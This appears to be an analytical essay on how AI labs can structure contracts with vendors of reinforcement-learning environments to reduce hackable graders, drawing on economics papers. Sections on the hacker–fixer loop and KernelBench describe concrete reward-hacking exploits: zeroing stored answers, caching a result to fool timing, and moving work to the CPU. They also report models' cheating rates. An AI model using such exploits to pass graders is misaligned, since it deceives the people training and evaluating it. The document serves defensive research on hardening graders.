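Take the earlier numerical example, with a vendor as the agent. A unit of effort is worth 10 to the lab if it goes into volume and 8 if it goes into integrity. The two compete for the vendor's hours (C₁₂ = 0.5), and the vendor would do 4 units of integrity work for its own satisfaction if it had nothing else to do. The lab counts tasks without error but sees integrity only through a noisy signal. Let n be the variance of that signal multiplied by r, the vendor's dislike of risk. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best pay rates are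 then

volume: 10 − 4n/(1 + n)  integrity: 8/(1 + n).

| Measure of integrity | Rate for volume | Rate for integrity | Effort on volume | Effort on integrity | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 50.7 |
| Very noisy (n = 3) | 7 | 2 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 58.7 |
| Noisy (n = 1) | 8 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 66.7 |
| Exact (n = 0) | 10 | 8 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 82.7 |

As the measure of integrity improves, the rate the lab pays for volume rises from 6 to 10, but the vendor's effort on volume stays the same, so the whole gain comes from better graders. The lab has to pay more for volume because the vendor, once paid for integrity too, would otherwise shift hours away from producing tasks.

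Noise alone isn't a serious obstacle. If a vendor has enough money not to mind risk, n is zero however noisy the signal is, and the lab can pay the full value of both kinds of effort. But the signal has to be right on average, and the vendor must be able to raise it only by improving its graders. A lab should therefore worry more about a check that vendors can learn to pass without improving their graders than about an imprecise one.

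### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

The most promising way to measure integrity is to have a model attack the grader. Zhong and colleagues automated both the attack and the repair in a *hacker–fixer loop*, in which three AI agents take turns:

1. The *solver* attempts the original task honestly, up to four times. If it never passes, the loop drops the task.
2. The *hacker* tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It has three attempts, and the later ones start with a summary of what has already failed. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust.
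3. The *fixer* studies the successful cheat and the grader's code, then changes the grader to reject the cheat. If it decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it changes nothing.
4. The solver attempts the repaired task. If it passes, the repair stays. Otherwise the loop undoes the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The last three steps repeat up to ten times, because closing one loophole often leads the hacker to another. The hacker can read the grader's code for most of this time, which a model in training normally can't. When several tasks use the same grading code, a repair for one can spread to the others.

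The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, and stronger models then attacked the repaired graders. On KernelBench, where a model has to write fast programs for graphics chips, the repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of successful cheating from 76% to 0% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 61% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 39% to 17%.

The KernelBench result is less general than it looks, because all the tasks share one grader and the zeros come from repairing it thoroughly. To save money, the loop had also used a fixed reference solution there instead of the solver. It therefore failed to detect that its repairs blocked a standard way of submitting code, and the final grader rejected every honest attempt. After a further repair, in which the fixer was shown an honest solution failing, the honest pass rate rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and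 the cheats still failed.

A lab that pays for resistance to attack therefore also has to measure how often honest work passes.

Some tasks can't be repaired. One Terminal-Bench task requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. A grader inside the container can't distinguish this from an ordinary deletion.

### Can a weaker model prepare a grader for a stronger one?

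A vendor has to harden its graders against models that it can't yet use. In October 2026, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tested how far a weaker model can do this. Its method first moves the grader into a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task asks for, so the model being graded can't tamper with the grader's tools. The loop then works much as before, but for each repair, a reviewing model must agree that the repair hasn't changed the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver must succeed without hints.

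Small versions of GPT-5.6 did the hardening. The table gives the results when Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, attacked the graders or attempted the tasks honestly:

| | Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | SETA (155 tasks) | KernelBench (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, before hardening | 69.9% | 90.1% | 93.1% |
| Attacks that succeed, after hardening | 12.1% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, if the attacker can read the grader's code | 63.1% | 74.2% | 81.1% |
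| Honest attempts that pass, before hardening | 93.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Honest attempts that pass, after hardening | 91.2% | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Estimated cost of hardening per task | $1.45 | $1.65 | $4.42 |

Much of the improvement came from the separate sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, it cut successful attacks from 69.9% to 30.1% before the loop had repaired anything, and on KernelBench it cut them to 3.1%. A separate grader is a useful requirement for a contract because a lab can check for it at delivery as easily as it can check whether the container starts.

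The third row shows that many loopholes remain. A model in training usually can't read the grader's code, but over hundreds of attempts it can learn something about the grader from the scores it receives. Hardening's protection in training therefore probably lies between the second and third rows.

The three tests are also worth running. Without them, the honest pass rate on Terminal-Bench fell to 71.2%, because nothing stopped the fixer from making graders too strict.

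### Using the loop at delivery

A lab could build an acceptance check from the same parts. It would run each delivered grader in a separate sandbox, have a strong model attempt the task honestly, and then have the model attack the grader. The lab could pay according to the share of tasks whose graders accept honest work and resist the attacks. Because the lab can use unreleased models, its attacks could be stronger than any the vendor can test against. The lab needs only the hacker, the solver and a judge to measure integrity, while the fixer is more useful to the vendor.

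Hardening a terminal task would cost little. The estimates in the table leave out some model calls, including those for judging attacks and reviewing repairs, but even ten times the estimate would be less than a tenth of a $200 price.

In the earlier example, the vendor earned $90,000 without hardening and $60,000 with five hours of hardening per task. If the lab found and rejected every hackable task, the vendor would earn $63,000 without hardening and $58,200 with it. So even with a perfect check, the vendor would earn more by skipping the hardening, unless the lab also penalized failures.

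Suppose the loop hardens the tasks with 15 minutes of an engineer's time per task and only halves the hackable share, from 30% to 15%. The vendor then earns about $74,600, before subtracting a few hundred dollars for computing, compared with $63,000 for unhardened tasks. If the lab catches only half of the hackable tasks, the vendor still gains from hardening, earning about $81,200 instead of $76,500.

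Parts of this are already in use. Terminal-Bench, for example, searches for exploits automatically. The data firm Turing runs its own attacks and writes, "Building the task isn't the expensive part. Validating it is." As a vendor, Turing has reason to stress its costs, but its validation includes human review, which the dollar figures for the loop don't cover.

At least one model developer attacks its training environments in this way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that searched the environments for loopholes. Each round of repairs exposed more loopholes, and the developers continued until the agent found none in any environment. Some of the coding tasks came from data vendors. Labs haven't disclosed whether they tie vendors' pay to such results.

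### What a sample can reveal

A lab can detect a problem in a batch without inspecting every task. If a share p of the tasks has a certain fault and the inspector always recognizes it, the chance of finding at least one case in n random inspections is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share with the fault | Chance that 100 inspections find a case | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
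| 3% | 95.2% | 99 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

The first row matches a real case, Anthropic's accidental training on its models' private reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT, that a model writes before it answers). The reward function had access to this reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that someone who looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received would probably have caught the error. It estimates that this would take a few person-hours, plus a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches such environments before training. The post acknowledges that these are an outsider's guesses.

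Redwood Research adds that the inspector must know that reasoning isn't supposed to be there. An inspector who doesn't know this won't report the fault however many examples they read, while one who recognizes it only half the time still has a 98% chance of finding it in 100 examples.

What the lab samples also matters. The post gives the figure as 8% of episodes in one place and 8% of environments in another, but the two can differ because some environments run much more often than others. If only 1% of environments were faulty, a random sample of 100 would reveal the fault 63% of the time. Sampling from actual training episodes avoids this problem, but a lab can't do that before it has trained on the tasks.

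An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so inspecting 100 episodes would almost certainly have found nothing. For such rare faults, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning text in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes. A lab can run this test on a very large number of attempts because the fault has an exact definition, but no comparable test exists for hackable tasks.

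Inspecting a sample also doesn't locate the faulty tasks outside it. If 800 tasks in a batch of 10,000 were faulty, inspecting 100 tasks would find about eight of them. The lab would know that the batch was bad, but it would still have to find the other 792 or send everything back.

To set a vendor's pay, however, the lab may only need to judge the batch as a whole. In the earlier example, 3% of tasks were hackable with hardening and 30% without. Suppose the lab attacks 30 random tasks and accepts the batch if no more than three turn out to be hackable. If the attacks find every loophole, a vendor that hardens its tasks fails this test about 1% of the time, and one that doesn't passes about 1% of the time.

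If the attacks find only half of the hackable tasks, the careless vendor passes 32% of the time. Lowering the limit to one hackable task reduces this to about 5%, though the careful vendor then fails about 7% of the time. So the lab can use imperfect attacks if it knows roughly how many hackable tasks they miss. Detecting smaller differences between vendors takes much larger samples, so it is risky to base fine differences in pay on a single batch.

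### How the measure can mislead

A vendor that knows which model and instructions the lab uses for its attacks can run the same attacks before delivery and stop hardening the environment once those attacks fail. The KernelBench experiments show that failed attacks can be poor evidence that a grader is secure. In one version, the hacker couldn't see the grader's code and repairs weren't shared between tasks. The grader was declared robust after two rounds of hardening, yet Claude Opus 4.7 still cheated in 61% of attempts, the same rate as before the hardening.

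Hardening also works less well against unfamiliar kinds of attack. On the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop more than halved the success rate of attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised itself. When the same model followed methods that human researchers had published, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

Even a long and inventive search for exploits can miss one. One KernelBench task in the October paper requires fast code that averages the numbers in a large array. The hacker first replaced the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros itself. After four repairs, it computed the right answer once, stored it, and returned the stored copy whenever the grader measured its speed. After a fifth repair, the hacker failed three times and the loop marked the task as robust. Claude Opus 5 then got around the grader by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor, because the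 grader timed only work on the graphics chip.

A check at delivery can't replace evidence from training, because a model in training searches harder for shortcuts than any of these tests do. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that its developers kept auditing during training because the model might discover shortcuts that their hack agent had missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, also describes audits before training, but says that "the real test came during training". Its developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run.

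A judge, usually another model, also has to decide whether a successful attack was really a cheat. Rajan cites a study in which a model recognized malicious code repairs with only 55.4% accuracy. In the Terminal-Bench tests by Zhong and colleagues, a judge found that 10% of the rewarded "attacks" were honest solutions. A lab that counted every rewarded attack as a cheat would penalize the vendor for graders that had correctly accepted good work.

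A lab can estimate these errors by planting loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds loopholes to text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Software records whenever a model opens the file, so no judge has to interpret what happened. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to command-line tasks. Both measure how often models cheat, but a lab could also use the method to test its acceptance check. If it added 50 tasks with planted loopholes to a delivery and the check flagged 40, the check would probably miss about a fifth of similar loopholes. The planted tasks would also show how often human reviewers dismiss true alarms, as some of Anthropic's did.

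The planted loopholes would have to resemble real ones. Roth and colleagues found that models read the hidden solution in 13% of trials on average but exploited planted programming errors in 35%. A check that finds obvious loopholes may still miss the subtle ones that matter most.

The evidence that hardening works comes from tasks in which code determines the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how developers tested rubrics for office work by writing answers that look right but don't solve the task. But with a legal memo, a lawyer may still have to confirm that such an answer is wrong. Labs can probably measure the integrity of coding tasks well enough to pay clearly careful vendors more than clearly careless ones. There is much less reason to think they can do this for expert work without automatic tests.

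### Should vendors know how the lab checks?

If vendors can learn to pass a fixed check, the lab can keep the check secret or keep changing it. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares the same choice in school exams to catching speeding drivers. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down only there. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, but only if the risk of a fine is high enough.

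Suppose a grader can have 40 kinds of loophole and the lab has time to test for ten. Closing one kind of loophole costs the vendor $15 per task, and each failed test costs it $100. If the lab announces which ten it will test, the vendor closes those and leaves the other 30 open. If the lab picks ten at random and keeps them secret, an open loophole has a 25% chance of costing $100. The expected loss of $25 exceeds the $15 cost of closing it, so the vendor closes all 40.

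Keeping the checks secret backfires if failing one costs the vendor little. If a failed test cost only $50, the expected loss would be $12.50 and the vendor would close none of the loopholes, whereas announcing the list would get ten of them closed. Lazear concluded that schools should announce exactly what a test covers when learning is hard for the students, and that a vaguer standard works better for more able students. By the same reasoning, secret checks suit skilled vendors with a lot to lose, and a weak new vendor may do better with a list.

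Concentrated checks can also work better than light checks of everything. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) argues that police who want to minimize crime may do best with random periods of intense surveillance. A lab could attack one batch in five very thoroughly instead of all of them lightly.

A lab could hide how much each result counts instead of hiding what it tests. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) extends Holmström and Milgrom's model to a case where the agent knows which of two tasks is easier for it and the principal doesn't. Under any published linear pay formula, at least one type of agent neglects one of the tasks, even if the principal offers a choice of formulas. The principal can instead pick at random between two formulas that favor different tasks, and reveal the pick only after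 the work is done. An agent that dislikes risk then works on both tasks, because neglecting either could mean low pay.

The principal must pay the agent more to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues proved that a transparent contract is better if the agent has no private knowledge of its costs, if it doesn't dislike risk enough for the uncertainty to make it balance its work, or if the principal doesn't much need the two tasks in balance. Many vendors seem to meet the conditions for secrecy. They know better than the lab which loopholes are easy to close, and the lab needs balanced work because a grader with one gap is still hackable however well the vendor has closed the others. A startup with two customers probably also dislikes risk, though a large data firm may not. But the model assumes that the principal can measure both tasks, so hiding the formula doesn't help a lab that can't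 detect loopholes.

Secret checks also make it harder for honest vendors to improve. A vendor that learns only that 12% of its batch failed doesn't know what to repair, and it can't contest a judge's mistake without seeing the evidence. An automated fixer needs this information too. On one task in the October paper, the fixer tightened a grader so much that a file some honest solutions need no longer reached the sandbox. It corrected the mistake on its next attempt, after the error message named the missing file.

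A lab can reduce this problem by keeping the attacks secret only until it has decided on payment. It could announce a general standard in advance, such as no successful cheat in 20 attempts by a strong model. After the decision, it would show the vendor every cheat that worked and use different attacks on the next batch. The vendor could then repair its graders and dispute wrong verdicts. The lab would have to keep finding new attacks, but each new model it trains should make that easier.

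## Which ways of paying vendors reduce the distortion?

Once a lab can find some of the hackable tasks it buys, it can decide how much money the vendor should lose for each one. It could also stop paying by the task, or rely on the vendor wanting another order. Labs may already do any of these things, but neither they nor their vendors seem to have published a holdback, refund or clawback clause for environments. Barber and Denain report prices and contract sizes from their interviews, but not what happens when a task is found to be faulty after payment. The comparison therefore relies on theory and on the invented vendor with 1,000 hours.

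### The break-even penalty

That vendor earned $90,000 and delivered 27 hackable tasks without hardening, compared with $60,000 and 1.8 hackable tasks with it. Skipping hardening therefore earns the vendor $30,000 more and adds 25.2 hackable tasks. Hardening becomes more profitable once the vendor expects to lose more than about $1,190 ($30,000/25.2) for each hackable task the lab accepts.

Refunding the $1,000 price doesn't give the vendor enough reason to harden tasks, even if the lab finds every hackable one. The refund only takes back what the hackable tasks earned, while hardening slows the production of all tasks, including the 70% that would have been sound anyway. Raising the price doesn't help either, because the break-even penalty rises with it, staying at about 1.19 times the price.

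If the lab finds only some of the hackable tasks, the penalty for each one it finds has to be larger:

| Chance that the lab finds a hackable task | Penalty needed per task found | Multiple of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,190 | 1.2 |
| 50% | $2,381 | 2.4 |
| 30% | $3,968 | 4.0 |
| 10% | $11,905 | 11.9 |

Automatic tools change these figures a lot. Suppose again that a tool halves the hackable share and takes 15 minutes of engineer time per task. Using it costs the vendor about $2,200 in lost income plus a few hundred dollars for computing, and removes about 14 hackable tasks, so the break-even penalty is less than $200. A $1,000 refund would then be enough even if the lab found only one hackable task in five. But completing the full five hours of hardening would cost another $27,800 and remove only 11 more hackable tasks, or about $2,400 each. A refund clause may therefore give vendors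 enough reason to run the tool, but not to do the careful work that comes after it.

The lab should also charge for graders that reject good work, so that the vendor can't avoid the penalty with overly strict tests.

### Clawbacks and holdbacks

At 30% detection and a penalty of $4,000 per task, a vendor that skips hardening can expect the lab to find about eight hackable tasks and charge it $32,400. But a stronger model might later expose all 27, raising the bill to $108,000, more than the vendor earned from the whole batch. By then the vendor will have spent much of the money on wages, and a small startup can close instead of paying. Its owners know this when they decide how much hardening to do, so they compare the $30,000 gain from skipping it with what the firm could actually lose, which may be much less than the contract says.

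A clawback therefore works best against a large firm with money in the bank. With a small firm, a holdback is safer because the lab already has the money. Suppose the lab keeps back half the price for six months and deducts $5,000 for each hackable task it finds, up to the amount it kept. At 30% detection, the vendor that skips hardening ends up with about $52,300 on average, and the vendor that does the hardening ends up with $57,300.

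If the lab kept back only a quarter of the price, no penalty would be large enough, because the vendor could lose at most $22,500 but would gain $30,000 by skipping the work. In this example, the lab has to keep back more than a third of the price.

Holding back half the price for six months is hard on a young firm. A vendor that, like Mercor, passes most of its revenue on to contractors couldn't pay them from the other half, so it would need savings or a loan until the first holdback came due. At 12% annual interest, borrowing $500 per task for six months costs $30, which the lab could cover with a slightly higher price. The problem also eases after six months, when the lab starts releasing money from an old batch whenever it holds back money from a new one.

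A longer holdback would cover more loopholes but tie up more of the vendor's cash. If next year's model is the first to find a loophole and the lab has already released the holdback, the vendor loses no money.

The lab saves money whenever it declares a task faulty. The contract therefore needs to define what counts as proof of a fault, such as a recorded cheat that the vendor can rerun. It should probably also waive the penalty for faults that the vendor reports first. Otherwise, a vendor that finds a loophole after delivery has a good reason to keep quiet. According to a former worker, at least one firm already discouraged bug reports.

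### Paying for time or cost

If the lab pays by the hour, the vendor earns as much for an hour of hardening as for an hour of writing new tasks, so the vendor no longer gains $30,000 by skipping the hardening. However, the vendor could earn $90 an hour by selling unhardened tasks to a less careful lab, and the lab has to match that rate. At $90 an hour, 1,000 hours cost the lab $90,000 and produce 60 accepted tasks, so each accepted task costs $1,500.

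The same is true of a holdback. A vendor that would end up with $57,300 under the terms above would rather earn $90,000 from a buyer that checks nothing, unless the careful lab paid nearly $1,600 per task. Better terms make tasks look more expensive, so a purchasing team that compares vendors by price per task may reject those terms.

Hourly pay also rewards slow work, which was Ge's complaint about long contracts. To guard against this, the lab needs either a rough idea of how long good work takes or a vendor that wants to finish.

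Under a *cost-plus* contract, the buyer reimburses the seller's documented costs and adds a fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit Laffont and Tirole with showing that concern for quality helps explain why buyers use such contracts. Under a fixed price, the seller keeps whatever it saves by doing less hardening. Under cost-plus terms, that saving goes to the buyer, so the seller has less reason to cut the work.

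A lab could apply this only to the hidden work, by paying $1,000 per accepted task and reimbursing hardening separately. It would have to pay $90 for each hour of hardening, because that is what the vendor earns by writing tasks for an hour. If the lab reimbursed only an engineer's wage of, say, $50, the vendor would still lose $40 for every hour of hardening. The vendor could also record writing time as hardening time. To make this more difficult, the lab could ask for a log of the attacks the vendor tried and the repairs it made.

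### Caps on volume

A lab can also limit how many tasks it buys. As before, an order for 60 tasks leaves the vendor with 333 hours, exactly enough to harden them all. A fixed fee for 60 tasks has the same effect, since the vendor would earn nothing for a 61st task.

The cap only works if the vendor can't sell those hours to someone else. An exclusive deal wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only the material sold, and the vendor could still write new tasks for another lab. The lab would have to require that the engineers work for nobody else that quarter.

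A cap also works better when the vendor uses salaried staff rather than contractors. A firm with five salaried engineers pays them whether or not they harden the tasks, but a firm that hires contractors by the hour can end their work after 667 hours and keep the money it would have spent on hardening. Even with salaried staff, someone at the vendor has to want to harden the tasks.

### Paying other people to break the tasks

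A lab can also pay a second firm to look for loopholes in the tasks, a division of work recommended in multitask theory. The lab could pay that firm a bounty for each loophole, since loopholes are much easier to count than careful work is to measure.

The right bounty depends on how good the graders are. Suppose an attacker spends 90 minutes on each task, finds every loophole and wants to earn $90 an hour, or $135 per task. If 30% of tasks are hackable, the attacker needs $450 per loophole. If only 3% are, the attacker needs $4,500. Attackers drawn by a fixed bounty will therefore leave as the graders improve, which is when the remaining loopholes are hardest to find. An hourly wage with a smaller bounty on top would keep their pay steadier.

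Bounties bring their own distortions. Attackers have a reason to report honest solutions as cheats and to look for the same easy flaw in a hundred tasks. Task writers could also leave loopholes for friends among the attackers to find, then split the bounty with them. The lab can limit this by paying once for each distinct flaw, checking every claim and hiding who wrote which task. It also needs someone to look for good work that the grader rejects, because attackers earn nothing by finding it.

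### Paying by training results

The lab ultimately wants a better model, so it could wait and pay for that. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) analyzes a buyer who hires a firm to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. A hospital might buy one to decide which patients to admit. The buyer can't see how much training data the firm paid for, but it can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own test cases.

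A firm paid a constant fee uses as little data as possible. Under certain conditions, the best contract for a limited budget pays the full sum if accuracy reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise. The basic model assumes that the buyer can measure the finished product and knows how accuracy depends on the amount of data.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a result by Ananthakrishnan and others, in which pay for performance comes close to the best possible outcome when a buyer hires people to collect training data. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that effort in that model means the amount of data, and that every data point is treated as correctly labeled, which a lab worried about bad graders can't assume.

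Liu and colleagues studied annotators who judge which of two model answers is better. They call the trained model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort. A lab that mixes many vendors' tasks has the same problem when it judges each vendor's work. The lab could train a model separately on each vendor's batch, but at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, an extra training run on 60 tasks would cost $144,000, more than twice the price of the hardened batch.

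Vendors would also have trouble checking the result. When Barber and Denain asked a founder whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to generate examples of good work, the founder said this would be "pretty hard to answer". If the lab reported a disappointing result, such a vendor couldn't tell whether its tasks or the lab's training methods had caused it.

Finally, a model's skill may improve even when the graders are bad, as the Python experiment with leaky tests suggested. Buyers could therefore use training results to award bonuses for useful tasks, but not to penalize hackable ones.

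Liu and colleagues instead base pay on an inspected sample of each annotator's work. They compare two-level pay with pay that rises steadily with measured quality, and calculate how far each falls short of the ideal in which the buyer sees quality directly. If the buyer inspects n pieces of work, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under two-level pay. Inspecting four times as much work therefore cuts the first shortfall to about a quarter and the second to a little under half.

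The threshold contract in *Delegated Classification*, which seems to contradict this, comes from a model with different assumptions. The buyer in that model has a fixed budget and the firm picks from a list of dataset sizes, whereas effort in the annotation model can take any value, as hours of hardening can. The annotation model therefore gives some support to deducting a sum for each faulty task in a sample, and less to an all-or-nothing payment for the batch. The advantage depends on the sample measuring quality without bias, which is hard to achieve when vendors know how the lab attacks their graders.

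### When inspection is expensive

Checking whether a grader for legal or financial tasks is hackable may take an expert's time. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers who first see a cheap signal of quality and then decide whether to pay for a better one. Its main case is a company buying answers from an AI provider that could secretly use a cheaper model. The buyer might check an answer's length for free and pay a person to read it only if the length looks promising. In tests on question-answering and coding data, contracts that adapted to the first signal did better than ones that couldn't.

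The model assumes that the buyer knows how likely each signal is at each level of effort. It also assumes that the provider never has to pay money back, which fits a small vendor.

Inspection can cost a buyer as much as the buyer gains from it. In one example from the paper, good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the provider 1, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The cheap signal is the same for both, and inspection costs 1. To get good work, the buyer has to spend 1 on inspection and pay the provider 1, which adds up to the full value of the work.

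The usual acceptance check is just as uninformative in the 1,000-hour example, where 90% of tasks pass with or without hardening, so the whole incentive to harden tasks has to come from the second look. A second look may cost a few dollars for a coding task. For a legal task, 90 minutes of an expert's time at Foody's rate of $150 an hour costs $225, so checking 30 tasks would cost $6,750, or 11% of a $60,000 batch.

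A lab can save money by inspecting at random, though only 3 to 4% in an example from *Clause for Concern*, an earlier version of the same work by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues. In that example, a buyer who inspects every time the first signal is good spends 6.6 in total. If inspection can only lower the provider's pay, inspecting 62.5% of those cases reduces the cost to 6.375. If the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, the best rate is 52.5% and the cost is 6.315.

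Without either restriction, there would be no best contract, because the buyer could always save more by inspecting less often and promising a larger reward when it does. A holdback rules this out because the vendor can't lose more than the lab has kept. If inspections are always accurate and a vendor forfeits the whole holdback when its batch fails, a lab that holds back half the price has to inspect more than two thirds of batches to make hardening worthwhile for the vendor. A lab that holds back the full price has to inspect only a little over a third.

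Such calculations require a fairly good idea of the vendor's costs, which a lab may not have. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) mentions contracts for text generation, again by Saig and others, that still work when the buyer is unsure of the provider's costs. A lab could also learn by trial and error. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a simulated buyer tried 21 pay shares on math problems and ended up close to the theoretical best. But it trained for 3,000 rounds against a provider whose behavior stayed fixed, while a lab with quarterly contracts gets four rounds a year from each vendor.

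### Does reputation already solve the problem?

A vendor that sells bad graders may lose its customers, so penalties could be unnecessary. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, worked out when the value of future dealings is enough to keep someone honest. In their model, an employer promises a bonus, b, for good work that both sides can recognize but a court can't verify. Breaking the promise saves b today, but the worker never trusts the employer again. If keeping the promise brings the employer a profit of V per period, and r is the interest rate, the employer keeps it only when

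V/r ≥ b.

In their numerical example, an employer with a 5% interest rate can credibly promise the ideal bonus. At 7%, the largest credible bonus is about 89% of the ideal, and at 10% no promise is credible. If the relationship may also end for other reasons, with probability q each period, and the ordinary interest rate is s, the r in the formula becomes (s + q)/(1 − q).

In their model only the employer is tempted to cheat, but the same reasoning applies to a vendor. Suppose a vendor delivers one batch a quarter and makes an honest profit of $15,000 on it, using the 25% rate from Foody's figures. Skipping hardening once brings in an extra $30,000. If the lab discovers the fault and traces it to the vendor, the lab never orders from that vendor again. The table assumes 3% interest per quarter.

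| Chance that the lab finds and traces the fault | Chance per quarter that orders end anyway | Extra delay before discovery | Expected loss of future profit | More than $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | None | $178,000 | Yes |
| 30% | 5% | None | $53,000 | Yes |
| 30% | 5% | One year | $39,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | None | $18,000 | No |
| 30% | 25% | None | $12,000 | No |
| 30% | 25% | One year | $3,400 | No |

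So the objection is right for some vendors. A firm with steady orders should harden its tasks even if the lab would catch weak ones only 30% of the time, and even if discovery took an extra year. But a vendor loses this motive if it doubts that there will be more orders, or if the lab can't trace faults back to it, as may happen when the lab trains on 20 vendors' tasks at once.

Vendors have some reason to doubt that demand will last. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been doing "substantially more in-housing". In September 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning. The pauses may not have affected orders, but they show vendors how quickly demand could change for reasons unrelated to their work.

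A vendor has less to lose if it can replace the customer. The table assumes that losing the customer costs the vendor the whole $15,000 a quarter. If the vendor could find another customer that brings in $10,000, it would lose only $5,000 a quarter, and the expected loss in the second row would fall from $53,000 to about $18,000. Reputation is weakest as an incentive when many labs want tasks and don't tell each other which vendors let them down.

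Performance bonuses can also work less well when a vendor is unsure of future orders. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) examines AI services that the customer can cancel at any time. Suppose the provider gets paid only if every answer so far has been good, and the customer cancels after the first bad one. The provider then never gets paid, so it might as well use the cheapest model.

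Paying for each success can also fail if the customer leaves after the first success, because the provider then receives one payment whichever model it used. In data that the paper analyzes, the better of two models succeeded 1.2 times as often as the cheaper one but cost 3.4 times as much, so the provider would choose the cheaper one.

Velasevic and colleagues propose tying pay to a running statistical test of whether the results so far look more like good service or cheap service. This protects both sides no matter when the contract ends, but it assumes that the buyer gets a signal of quality at every step. A lab that discovers loopholes a year later doesn't get that signal. Such a lab can still settle each batch's holdback separately, on a fixed date, even if it has stopped ordering. A bonus for a whole year without faults would be a poor substitute, since the lab could avoid paying it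 by ending the contract in month eleven.

### Bonuses that depend on judgment

A lab can also use its own judgment to reward quality. Suppose it promises a $35,000 bonus for each quarter in which it considers the graders well hardened. The bonus is more than the vendor gains by skipping that work, but the lab might be tempted to find fault and keep the money. With the interest rate above and a 5% chance each quarter that the relationship ends, the lab does better to keep its promise if the relationship is worth more than about $2,900 a quarter to it. If the chance is 25%, the relationship has to be worth more than about $13,100 a quarter.

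*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) applies the same idea to relational contracts between companies. Because these contracts depend on results that both companies can see, a lab that refuses to pay the bonus should show the vendor the cheats it found. The vendor is better protected if it owns the tasks and can sell them to someone else when the lab doesn't pay. But ownership also gives the vendor a reason to make tasks that any lab would buy instead of the tasks this lab needs.

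The welding-equipment maker Lincoln Electric combined a strong piece rate with supervisors' judgment. According to the 1993 paper by Baker and colleagues, workers got about half their pay from the piece rate and half from a yearly bonus, which supervisors set by judging things like dependability, quality and cooperation. Workers also put their names on what they made and corrected faults in their own time, including those customers found. One company's success doesn't prove that the combination works elsewhere, but a lab could copy most of it by recording who wrote each task and requiring free repairs.

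Adding a better automatic check doesn't always strengthen such an arrangement. In the 1993 model, an employer has less to lose by breaking its promise if a measurable target is good enough on its own, because it can fall back on a contract that uses only the target. If the target alone is too poor to make the work profitable, adding it can make the relationship more valuable and so give the employer more reason to keep its promise. In some cases, neither the target nor the promise would work alone, but the two work together. A lab with a mediocre check and a vendor it trusts may be in that position.

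### Which terms suit which purchase

Given these costs and weaknesses, the best terms depend mostly on how well the lab can check graders and how much the vendor has to lose:

| Purchase | Terms that fit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks from a large, well-funded firm | Price per task, with a clawback of several times the price for each loophole found | The lab finds too few loopholes, or finds them after the clawback expires |
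| Coding tasks from a small startup | Price per task, with around half held back for six months | The vendor runs out of cash or refuses the terms |
| Expert work that software can't check | Payment for time, with other experts paid to attack a sample | Slow work, and loopholes that the experts also miss |
| Regular orders from a trusted vendor | Price per task, free repairs and a bonus based on the lab's judgment | Orders become uncertain, or the lab can't trace faults |
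| A single order from a seller that may soon leave the trade | Thorough inspection before any payment | Loopholes that only later models find |

A new vendor could start with a small order and a large holdback, and move to lighter terms once several batches have held up against newer models. The lab would have to tighten the terms again before reducing its orders, because the reduction would leave the vendor with less future business to protect.

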